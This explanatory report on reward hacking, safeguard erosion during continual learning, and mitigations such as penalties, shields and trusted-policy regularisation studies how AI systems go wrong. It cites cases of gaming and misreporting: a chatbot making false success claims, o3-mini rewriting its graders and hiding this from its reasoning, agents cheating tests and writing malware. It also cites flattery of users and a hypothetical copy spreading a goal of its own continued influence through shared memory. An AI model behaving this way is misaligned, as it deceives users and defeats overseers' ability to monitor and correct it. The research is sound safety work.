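Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Giving the traffic system finer control over acceleration left its reward about the same but worsened the true result. Better information about infections slightly worsened the pandemic policy's true result, because the true objective included political costs that the reward ignored. With longer training in the Atari game, the reward and the true score both rose at first, but then the true score fell while the reward kept rising. The Atari test most resembles a system that keeps learning, because only the amount of training changed.

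In most of the tasks, episodes with a higher reward also tended to have a better true result, even for networks that had learned to exploit the reward, so this correlation often failed to reveal the problem. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted network. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where random guessing would score 50%.

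These results show that passing a test at one level of ability is weak evidence about the next, but they don't show that greater ability always makes things worse. Four of the nine rewards caused no such harm. In one, the game rewarded the program for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the larger networks flew better and collected more points. The networks were small, every task was a simulation, and most comparisons were between separately trained networks instead of one system at different stages. It is still unknown how often a deployed product crosses such a threshold.

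### The nearest strategy that is still allowed

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes what may happen when designers add a penalty for each new exploit. If a penalty rules out a system's best option, the next-best option is often a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

In the essay's thought experiment, an AI's goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for doing so. It then considers cocaine, and after that a new drug that the penalties don't cover. When the programmers prohibit all such drugs, it plans to build a separate machine to administer them, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements for heroin. Each new rule blocks the latest plan but doesn't change the goal that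 produced it.

The dispatcher can follow the same pattern without any plan. Suppose the company has set the cancellation penalty at 1 and limited the orders per courier. On a day with 80 easy orders and 20 difficult ones, the dispatcher now attempts them all, and its expected score is 56. In spring the company lets it adjust the delivery area to react quickly to storms. The nightly updates soon favour turning away distant customers, whose requests then never become orders. The same 20 people still get no dinner, and the expected score returns to 64, what it was when the dispatcher cancelled their orders.

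| Rule the company adds | What happens next to the 20 difficult orders |
|---|---|
| A cancellation costs 1 | The app says it does not deliver to that address |
| A refused address costs 1 | The app quotes two hours, and the customers give up |
| No quote may exceed 45 minutes | The app shows those customers two restaurants, and they order elsewhere |

The second and third evasions became possible only when the company let the dispatcher set quotes and choose which restaurants to show. While cancelling was the only way to refuse an order, the penalty for cancellations covered every refusal. Each new feature gave the dispatcher another way to refuse orders, and nobody had revisited the penalty.

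The rules also leave the dispatcher with an incentive to avoid difficult orders. A difficult order loses 0.4 points on average, so the dispatcher gains 0.4 by getting rid of one in any way that loses no points. The company could remove this incentive by adding a little over 0.4 to the reward for each difficult order attempted. But it would then need to predict reliably which orders are difficult, and the dispatcher would gain if easy orders were labeled difficult.

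Yudkowsky expects the problem when a system searches for whatever scores well, the setting is too complicated for people to list all the similar options, and the designers can't define exactly what they want. These conditions don't require intelligence or intent, and ordinary training can supply the search. The argument applies to tasks that meet these conditions, so it doesn't prove that every list of rules will fail.

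A commenter called Paul largely agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger, but replies that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises something and excludes bad solutions with improvised penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". Developers have since used a similar approach. Cursor, for example, penalised Composer's broken tool calls and changed the reward when it asked too many questions.

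Jackson and colleagues' account is evidence that companies use patches, but not that the patches failed, because they do not report that Composer then found a neighbouring exploit. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot is better evidence of failure. It made false claims of success, and when a filter removed them, it began discouraging bookings instead. Its users were simulated, but this is the predicted pattern in a trained system.

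### Tasks small enough for hard limits

Yudkowsky also says that a prohibition can work in noughts and crosses, where a designer can forbid a program to play in the centre and check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent to it. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define winning exactly, so a program that aims to win doesn't need a series of patches defining good play.

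For more complex tasks, he recommends a list of permitted actions instead of a growing list of forbidden ones. The company could allow the dispatcher only to assign orders to couriers, and require every accepted order to leave within 15 minutes. People would decide the delivery area, the quotes and the restaurants on display. The dispatcher could then use none of the evasions in the table, whatever it learned. Industrial controllers often rely on hard limits of this kind.

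Such a limit is enough when the action itself is harmful. Refusing an address is an action, so the company can remove that option. But a courier may run a red light as a consequence of many assignments that each look acceptable alone, and no list of permitted assignments rules that out. Similarly, a pricing program with a maximum price can still learn to keep prices below the maximum but above the competitive level.

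Narrow limits also rule out useful actions. A dispatcher that can't shrink the delivery area, for example, can't do so to protect couriers from a sudden storm. Hard limits can therefore make a set of constraints complete, but only for tasks where people can describe every permitted action and are willing to give up the rest. If the company later adds an action, it has to check the whole set again.

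### Correcting the reward from experience

A complete set of constraints matters less if people can repair a reward as problems appear. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, propose making such repairs in future AI systems that would learn mainly from their own actions over months or years. They regard continued learning as partly a safety advantage.

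"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes basing rewards on measured consequences instead of a person's prior judgement. For example, a report from someone who has eaten a cake is more informative than an expert's opinion of the recipe. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user wanted to become fitter, or on exam results if the user wanted to learn Spanish.

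Training would then use the user's satisfaction to adjust the reward, in a process called *bi-level optimisation*. Let φ be the settings of the reward network, r_φ the reward it produces and F the user's feedback. At the lower level, the system looks for the policy π_φ that earns the most reward r_φ. At the upper level, training changes φ to raise F(π_φ), the feedback on that policy. A small amount of feedback could therefore direct a large amount of automatic learning.

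Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward step by step. In the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, they say, signs of human concern would change the reward before the AI used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise those goals when someone exploits them. They add that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods.

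Their proposal resembles the repeated updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, so it depends on similar conditions. Feedback has to reveal what the current reward is missing, the correction has to arrive before serious damage, and the system must not interfere with the correction. User satisfaction is also a proxy. Some medicines lower heart rate without improving fitness, and a user might be delighted with the lower number anyway.

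Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the proposal leaves the main technical problem unsolved. A system trained this way gets its reward from signs that people are satisfied, and it can produce those signs by deceiving or pressuring people as well as by helping them. He expects a sufficiently capable system to become callous towards people, whether it thinks explicitly about its reward or has learned that callous behaviour is rewarded. Such a system would also have a reason to hide anything that might lead people to change its reward, so the signs of concern that Silver and Sutton rely on might never appear.

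Byrnes expects developers to go on fixing flagrant lying and cheating in present systems, because those faults produce clear feedback. He worries about future systems whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He also accepts that continued learning helps with unfamiliar situations, since a situation stops being unfamiliar once the system has met it and learned from it. The exceptions are irreversible actions and situations that the system deliberately avoids.

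The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether serious faults will show up in feedback in time. Neither has proved its case, because Silver and Sutton outline an idea without testing it and Byrnes is predicting the behaviour of systems that do not yet exist. Evidence from smaller systems supports part of each view. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days and withdrew the update, although users' votes may have helped to cause the problem. However, the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to mislead the users whose ratings rewarded it, and the ratings did not reveal the deception.

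## Does further learning weaken the safeguards a system started with?

Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a system's reward one fault at a time. This works only if the system keeps earlier corrections as it learns. Suppose the dispatcher's engineers train it in a simulated winter to allow couriers extra time on icy streets, then release it in April. By October it has had about 180 nightly updates, none of which included ice. When the first frost comes, the dispatcher may no longer allow the extra time, although nobody removed the rule.

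### How harmless data overwrites safety training

A neural network usually doesn't store what it learned about safety in separate weights. The same weights help a language model write code, solve equations and refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Training on new data adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that data, regardless of what else those weights do, which is how a network loses things it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting).

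Harmless training data can weaken a safeguard, as a hypothetical model with two weights shows. The weight u applies when a request is dangerous, and the weight v applies to every request for instructions. The model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the sum of the weights that apply. Safety training has set u to 4 and v to −2. The developer then trains the model on maths problems. They all ask for instructions and the model should refuse none of them, so v falls to −5.

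| | Refuses harmless requests (s = v) | Refuses dangerous requests (s = u + v) |
|---|---|---|
| After safety training | 12% | 88% |
| After maths training | Under 1% | 27% |

No maths problem contained anything dangerous, so the weight u is still 4 and nothing in the new data corrected the drop in refusals. If the developer had mixed in some dangerous requests with refusals as the right answers, training could have raised u while it lowered v. With u at 7, the model would again refuse 88% of dangerous requests. Mixing old examples into new training is called *replay*.

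### How much safety a model loses

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how much further training weakened the safeguards of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. They first gave it safety training with 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Then they trained separate copies to solve maths problems, label film reviews as positive or negative, and write code. The table gives the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, as judged by another model.

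| Method of further training | After maths | After film reviews | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC, which resists changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| LwF, which keeps the model's internal response to new data close to the safe version's | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| DER, a form of replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

DER stores some harmful requests along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word. Further training then minimises

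error on the new task + λ · average of ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where x is a stored request, z the safe model's scores, f(x) the current model's scores, and λ the weight on staying close to them. The store was only 5% of the size of the new data, or 250 examples for maths. DER cost some performance, since the share of maths problems solved was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% after ordinary training. But the model could clearly learn most of the maths without becoming unsafe.

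Alssum and colleagues also replaced a tenth of the new data with harmful examples, as a malicious customer might. Attack success rates were between 76.7% and 86.9% after ordinary training, and between 1.7% and 5.9% with DER. LwF did about as well on maths at that level, with a rate of 2.7%, but its rate rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful. DER's rate was only 4.8% when three tenths of the data was harmful.

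The models trained with DER on the poisoned data also refused 9 to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary training. A developer who looked only at attack success would miss this drawback for users.

These experiments used one round of safety training followed by one new task. The safety training was also brief, so it may have been easier to undo than a commercial model's. The 66% figure is good evidence that training on harmless data can remove safeguards, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much of its safeguards a current product would lose.

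### Which examples do the damage

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, started from models that their developers had already made safe. They took about 15,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers, and calculated how strongly each would push on the model's weights:

G_i = ‖∇L(x_i, y_i; θ₀)‖.

Here L is the model's error on example i, with instruction x_i and answer y_i, and θ₀ denotes the weights before further training. A large G_i means the example's answer is far from what the model would have written. The researchers then trained copies of each model on 3,000 examples chosen in different ways and measured attack success.

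| Examples used | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Those with G_i closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| A random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Those with the largest G_i | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Every copy received the same number of examples, so the amount of data does not explain the differences. According to Bach and colleagues, the damaging examples typically demand a very short answer, such as a single label, where the model would have written a paragraph. They argue that such examples undo the later stages of training and pull the model back towards what it was before its developer made it safe. The models' outputs did move in that direction, but when the researchers compared the gradients with the direction back to the earlier weights, they found a modest link, which appeared in different parts of the two networks.

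The film reviews in Alssum and colleagues' tests fit this explanation badly, because training on their single-label answers did the least damage. One possible reason is that a model trained to reply "positive" or "negative" becomes less likely to write out harmful instructions, which would lower its attack success rate without making it more likely to refuse.

Bach and colleagues also trained models on four tasks in a row, which is closer to continual learning. On average over the four stages, attacks on Qwen 2.5 succeeded 36.7% of the time with ordinary training and 10.2% of the time with examples near the median. For Llama 3.1, the rates were 44.2% and 18.3%, with large swings between stages. Capping the size of each update, a common precaution, lowered Qwen 2.5's rate only to 31.2%, so it is not a substitute for choosing the examples.

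Discarding the examples with the largest gradients may preserve old safeguards. But these are the examples where the model's behaviour differs most from the answer it should have given, so discarding them may also remove the unfamiliar situations that Behdin and colleagues want a deployed system to learn from.

A model can also lose much of its safety margin before its refusals change. Earlier research had found that a model tends to stay safe as its weights change, up to a point where safety collapses abruptly. Bach and colleagues measured the distance to that point by moving a model's weights in 100 random directions until it became unsafe. Training on the examples with the highest gradients left 62 to 72% of the original margin, while training on examples near the median left 83 to 88%. Two checkpoints with similar refusal rates could therefore respond very differently to the next update.

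### Agents that change themselves

An agent can change without new data from its developer. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that train on tasks they invent, accumulate memories, build their own tools or rearrange the steps they follow.

Researchers tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems and learns from trying to solve them. Every model they tested was less safe after this training, though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two models that they trained for 200 steps and tested every ten, safety declined gradually. They also tested an agent that operates a computer. Before it trained on tasks matched to its own failures, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

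Strategies that an agent saves in memory can weaken its safeguards. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Researchers then asked it for harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. Forgetting in the weights cannot explain this drop, because the weights had not changed.

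Another experiment let an agent rearrange its own steps over 20 rounds to improve its programming. It ended up writing three answers to each request and choosing one. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, so it chose a working piece of malware over a harmless imitation. The agent refused 36.3% of harmful requests before the changes and 5.6% after them. The extra attempts alone could account for the whole fall. If the agent now refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, and the attempts are independent, the expected rate is 0.363³, or 4.8%.

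The researchers tried a simple remedy for each problem. They told the agent with memories to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and they told the other agent to consider safety in its selection step.

| Change to the agent | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies in memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Strategies in memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
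| New sequence of steps | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New sequence of steps | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory comparison does not establish the cause. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without thinking critically about it. Alternatively, any long text about programming may make a harmful request look like one more programming task.

An agent can also learn to exploit its ratings from its memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which some action had earned good feedback, then presented a case where that action was wrong. One medical agent, given a history in which reassurance had been rated well, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5, chose the previously successful action against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without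 the memories. The researchers wrote these histories to mislead, so the figure does not show how often ordinary use would produce misleading ones.

In a customer service simulation, the agent's history developed on its own. The agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. The simulation covered only one scenario, with ten test questions at each check, but one misleading experience can apparently be enough to weaken an agent's safeguards. The models that trained on their own problems got worse gradually.

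The results for tools are weaker evidence of decline. Eight models built and reused insecure tools in 65.5% of 25 test cases on average, but there was no earlier, safer stage to compare them with. A saved tool can carry its faults into new work. One agent made a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

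### Does learning to cheat make a system worse in other ways?

So far, safeguards have mostly weakened as a by-product of harmless learning. A system that learns to exploit its reward might also start to behave badly in other situations. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects and to praise Hitler. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

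Later that year, Anthropic researchers reported a similar spread from reward hacking. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks from the company's own training and then misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's models or training methods, so Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

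The researchers used four open models and hard programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. A program could, for example, signal success and exit before the tests ran. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles and papers about the loopholes, then left the loopholes out of the prompt.

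All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the loopholes were in the prompt. With the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but both GPT-OSS models did not. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the worst run with documents alone, a small Olmo model misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across the tests. Most of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. The same model misbehaved only 2.5% of the time on questions from the original research on emergent misalignment.

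Even the 12.8% is hard to attribute to cheating, because a comparison model trained on the same problems without working loopholes also became slightly worse. In two of the four models, the documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. The larger Olmo model gave clearer evidence, since it misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The experiment shows that reward hacking can spread, but not that it usually does.

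A later Anthropic study suggests that the spread has limits. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus in August 2026 on the worst training environments they could find, including malformed and impossible tasks. This model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on benchmarks. But it did no worse than the normal model on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

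The two Anthropic results may both be right. Whether cheating spreads could depend on what else the model has learned, or on how it interprets the cheating. Evans and colleagues found that a model could write insecure code without becoming worse in general if the user said the code was for a cybersecurity class. Similarly, a model that treats cheating as part of passing a test might cheat only on tests. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, and this report's account of Hacker Opus is second-hand.

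A system that keeps learning after deployment may not have such a clear boundary between graded and ordinary work. Cursor turns users' reactions to Composer into rewards, so Composer's ordinary work is also graded. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them, and a monitor in deployment counts as a grader. If a model learned to treat every user as a grader, behaviour that Hacker Opus showed only under visible grading could appear in normal use. However, people are harder to hack than an automatic test. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that models recognise this and misbehave towards people more subtly, for instance through flattery. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings behaved much like this.

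Good behaviour in a test without a visible grader also gives only limited reassurance. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. Such audits would also go out of date if a model kept learning after release.

### Could a system's goals drift?

The *drift hypothesis* is that the goals a developer trained into a system, and not just its refusals, could change during deployment. It concerns systems more capable than today's, and no experiment described here has measured such a change. The argument rests on three possible causes.

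One reason further learning can weaken safeguards is that the developer no longer chooses the training data. Before release, a company can remove tasks that reward dishonesty and add examples of good conduct. After release, updates reinforce whatever behaviour does well at the job. People paid by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople can become more manipulative. A system that learned from billing or sales work might change in the same way, even if every customer were satisfied.

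Reflection could also weaken safeguards. A system with several goals will meet cases where they conflict, and it may resolve these conflicts by adopting a simpler goal that seems to cover them all. A support agent trained to be honest and helpful might conclude that both matter because customers value them, and from then on aim for customers' approval. A chatbot without memory would lose that conclusion when the conversation ended, but an agent with lasting memory could keep it and build on it. However, an agent might reflect only on how to do its work and never on what the work is for. Even if it did reflect on its purpose, thorough training before release might keep its goals stable.

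Goals could also spread between copies of a system that share memories or updates. Suppose 1,000 copies write to the same memory, and one of them comes to value its own continued influence. That copy would have a reason to write notes that pass the goal on, whereas a copy that came to prefer short sentences would not. The goal of continued influence could therefore spread more than other goals, even if it rarely arose.

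Frequent updates would make any such change harder to notice. Suppose a system refuses 99% of harmful requests at release and each update removes one refusal in 2,000. No ordinary test could detect a loss that small. If the system were updated every five hours, as Composer sometimes is, it would receive 1,752 updates in a year, and its refusal rate would fall to 99% × 0.9995^1752, or about 41%. Every update could pass a check that compared each version only with the previous one. Real losses might not be so steady, and later training might reverse some of them.

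### Limits, readable memories and repeated safety training

The case for drift is much stronger if nothing limits how far a system can move from the version its developer tested. Developers can penalise movement away from that version, but the evidence that this works is discouraging. When Bach and colleagues penalised differences from the safe model's outputs, attack success over the four tasks fell only from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen 2.5 and rose slightly for a smaller Qwen model. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty sometimes produced models that cheated while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the problem. These models misbehaved less in other tests, but their cheating was harder to see.

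A large enough reward can still outweigh a penalty of this kind. A developer could instead freeze most of the weights and let the system change only a memory of limited size. If the memory is in plain language, people can read, correct and delete it. Shao and colleagues traced the refund problem to particular rounds because they had logs of what the agent did. They could also completely reverse their coding agent's loss of refusals, since deleting the strategies restored the original model.

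But reading a memory does not always reveal the danger. The coding agent's strategies came from ordinary software repairs, so a reviewer looking for harmful entries might have found nothing to delete. Text is also easy to copy, which could help a bad idea spread between agents.

Repeated safety training is better supported by evidence, at least against forgetting. The food-delivery company could include some icy days from its simulator in every nightly update, much as DER did with harmful requests. Mixing in safety examples from the beginning may work better than adding them afterward. When Shao and colleagues gave a model a short course of safety training after it had finished training on its own problems, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't prove that starting early is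 better, but a system that updates every night could easily include safety examples from the start.

Replaying safety examples during training is less promising when the reward itself favours the harmful behaviour. Training on maths problems doesn't reward a model for answering dangerous requests, so a few hundred safety examples can be enough to preserve its safeguards. Mixing in safety examples did little for Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which simulated users rewarded for harmful advice.

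## Which technical measures reduce these failures, and by how much?

When the reward favours a harmful behaviour, developers have to change the reward or stop the system from acting on it. Cursor changed Composer's reward by hand after each fault, and a Lagrange multiplier increases the penalty for violations only after they have happened. Several other methods try to keep a fault from spreading. Most of the evidence for them comes from training runs that end, so it doesn't show how well they would work in a system that keeps learning.

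### Penalties with an exact detector

A penalty works best when software can identify every violation with certainty. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a task. A model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file tests it. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test accept anything. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes, while the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

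They first trained a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these cheated. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model cheated on over 96% of problems. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty p for each hack:

- An honest solution earns 1.
- A hack earns 1 − p.
- A failed attempt earns 0.

Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought the hacking rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model's share of genuinely solved problems recovered and kept rising.

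A penalty of 0.25 works even though a hack still earns 0.75, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one attempt is honest and three are hacks, the average is about 0.81, so training favours the honest one. If the group contains no honest solution, the hacks outscore the failures and training favours cheating. The penalty should therefore work well on problems that the model can sometimes solve and badly on those it can't. With a detector this reliable, a developer could raise the penalty to 1, so that a hack earned no more than a failure.

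Telling the model not to cheat was less successful. Instructions in the prompt suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but a strict version reduced the share of problems solved to zero and a milder one left it near 40%. Removing o4-mini's cheating solutions before any training worked best, keeping hacking near zero while the model solved about 78% of problems. Filtering suits a fixed collection of examples, which a developer has to check only once. It would do less for a system that finds new exploits after deployment, and two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to cheat without seeing any examples of cheating.

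The detector is simple because every hack in this task requires a forbidden change to a file, which a program can find by comparing the file with the original. Composer's broken tool calls were also simple to detect, since software can check a call's format exactly. Its needless clarifying questions were harder to detect because no program can tell for certain whether a question was needed.

A penalty deters cheating less when some hacks go undetected. Continued training can also increase the undetected share, because undetected hacks earn full reward. Khalifa and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3-mini at first openly rewrote its grading scripts. Under stronger pressure, it learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning and kept cheating.

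Some evidence suggests that a penalty discourages cheating in general, not just the kind it detects. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on ordinary programming problems, where a model could cheat without changing any forbidden file by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into its program. Among solutions that passed the visible tests on one set of problems, the share that cheated was 38% for models trained without a penalty and 15% for those trained with the largest one. On a harder set, it fell from 14% to 3%. These rates are less certain than those for the number task because the researchers used another model to identify the cheating, and its labels agreed only moderately with human judgments on some of the problems.

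### Hard limits outside the reward

A developer can also use *action masking*, which sets a forbidden action's probability to zero before the policy chooses, so the system cannot take that action however much reward it would earn. If the dispatcher would assign an order with a probability of 50%, hold it with 30% and cancel it with 20%, masking cancellation raises the probability of assigning to 62.5% and of holding to 37.5%.

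Some actions are safe at one moment and dangerous at another, so masking a fixed list of actions is not enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a more general method, in which a separate program called a *shield* stops the learning system from breaking a rule about sequences of events. For example, a rule might require a courier carrying two orders to deliver one before receiving a third. The developer writes the rule in formal logic and supplies a simplified model of the environment, and an algorithm builds the shield from these. In the paper's simulated tests, shielded systems did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better.

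A shield suits a continuously learning system because it doesn't depend on how the policy works. The company can update the dispatcher every night and keep the same shield. But the shield needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, and that model can become outdated. If couriers switch from bicycles to mopeds, a shield that uses the old travel times may approve schedules that are now unsafe, even if the policy hasn't changed.

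Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested limits of this kind on two real plants that chill water for air conditioning. One plant served a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The control system came from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. The limits covered the system's own settings and 24 quantities derived from sensor readings, such as temperatures.

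The system retrained its neural networks every day on all the data so far, then controlled the plant as follows:

1. It generated 100,000 combinations of settings that respected the limits on settings.
2. For each combination, the networks predicted the energy use and the future sensor readings.
3. It discarded any combination whose predicted readings came too close to a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, allowing for uncertainty, and occasionally tried another to gather data.

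"Too close" depended on how much the networks disagreed. If μ is their average prediction, σ the spread of their predictions and u the limit, a combination was acceptable when

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where α sets the margin of safety. Suppose water must not exceed 10°C and α is 2. A predicted temperature of 9.2°C passes if the spread is 0.3°C, because 9.2 + 0.6 = 9.8. It fails if the spread is 0.5°C, because 9.2 + 1.0 = 10.2.

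The limits on settings always hold because the system never considers anything outside them, but the limits on sensor readings hold only if the predictions are right. If a pump wears out and the water warms faster than it used to, the system may accept settings that break the temperature limit until the networks have learned from the new data. The spread in their predictions may not reveal the error, because networks trained on the same old data can make the same wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues considered using penalties instead, but found it very hard to work out how large the penalty for each violation should be.

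The system used about 9% less energy than Trane's existing controller in one building and 13% less in the other. The researchers alternated the two controllers daily so that both faced similar weather. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the trials as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

Luo and colleagues report that the system achieved these savings while satisfying its constraints, which is encouraging because the policy changed every day. But they allowed small violations and made manual adjustments when necessary. The building's own control software also checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment. The trials are therefore stronger evidence for the whole arrangement, including the engineers and the building's software, than for the learned predictions alone.

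Recent simulations are less encouraging. The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed often broke its limit during training, even though the simulator did not change. Staying within limits is harder for a system whose surroundings change while it learns, and there is little direct evidence of how often such a system would break them. AI Council's *Lessons From RL Systems That Looked Fine Until They Didn't*, the abstract of a practitioner's talk, claims that training inside hard boundaries improves stability across repeated retraining, but gives no figures.

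### Staying close to a trusted policy

If nobody can list the forbidden actions, a developer can penalise the system for behaving differently from a policy that already works acceptably. Language model developers usually do this by maximising

J(π, R̃) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here J(π, R̃) is the expected proxy reward of policy π, π₀ is the trusted policy, and λ is the weight on staying close to it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the new policy encounters. It is zero if the policies are identical. If the trusted policy chooses each of two actions 50% of the time and the new policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37.

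*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why staying close to a trusted policy can help. Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective in the behaviour they have seen. For example, when people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. The correlation breaks when a system finds unusual behaviour, as it did when a car stopped on the slip road in Pan and colleagues' traffic task. A system that avoids states rarely seen under the trusted policy is more likely to stay where the proxy is reliable.

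However, a policy can make nearly the same choices as the trusted one and still end up in very different states. Suppose the couriers can deliver 100 orders an hour. The trusted dispatcher accepts 100 an hour, and a new version accepts 105. Almost all their decisions are the same, so the KL penalty is small, but after ten hours the new version has a backlog of 50 orders, which the trusted dispatcher never creates. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of a diabetic patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time produced blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

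They therefore penalise differences in how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. Write μ for these frequencies under the new policy and μ₀ for the frequencies under the trusted one. The measure they recommend is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1.

If long queues occur 1% of the time under the trusted policy and 20% under the new one, χ² is 0.2²/0.01 + 0.8²/0.99 − 1, or about 3.65. KL for the same frequencies is about 0.43. χ² grows much faster than KL when the new policy often visits a state that was rare under the trusted policy.

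It also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy. If both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

With a correlation of 0.8 and χ² at 3.65, the subtracted term is about 1.15. A new policy that raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations is therefore guaranteed to raise the true reward by at least 0.44 standard deviations. A policy that raises the proxy by only 1 standard deviation might be worse than the trusted policy.

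Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of closeness in simulators that could compute the true reward. In the table, 0% is the trusted policy's result and 100% is the result of training directly on the true reward.

| Task | Close in actions (KL) | Close in states and actions (χ²) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling traffic | 70% | 84% |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | 1% | 11% |
| Giving insulin | −3% | 86% |
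| Watering tomatoes in a small grid world | 18% | 124% |

The last figure exceeds 100% because training on the true reward did not find the best possible policy. With no penalty for distance, every system did far worse than the trusted policy, and on the insulin task its score was about eight times as negative as the trusted policy's. Keeping the system close to the trusted policy in states and actions worked better on all four tasks, but it achieved little of the possible improvement on the pandemic task. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of closeness are equivalent. Chi-squared scored 16.94 in that setting and KL scored 16.81, a small difference given the variation between runs.

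These figures are for the best λ the researchers tried for each method, which they could identify because they knew the true reward. A company that relies on a proxy can't choose λ this way because it doesn't know its true reward. The theory suggests a value for λ, but that value depends on r, which the company would have to estimate from cases where it can judge the true result.

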